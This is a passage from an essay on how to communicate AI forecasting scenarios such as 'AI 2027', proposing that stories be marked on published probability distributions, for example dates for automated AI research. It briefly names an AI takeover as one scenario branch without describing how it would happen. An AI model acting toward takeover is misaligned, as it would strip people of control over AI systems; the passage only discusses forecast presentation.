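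The remaining possibility is to publish a probability distribution and mark the stories on it. A chart of possible dates for automated AI research could have a dot where *AI 2027* falls, and readers would see that most of the authors' probability lay on later dates. This corrects the most common mistake among readers of *AI 2027*, and it doesn't require odds for a whole story. It works only for ordered quantities, such as dates, temperatures or unemployment rates. A takeover and a treaty have no positions on a common scale, so the chart would need separate conditional odds at the branch point.

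The evidence for marked distributions is still indirect. Newspapers muddled the AI Futures Project's published medians in January 2026, but the medians were on other pages, not marked on the story itself. No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI scenarios in all three formats and compared what they came to believe.
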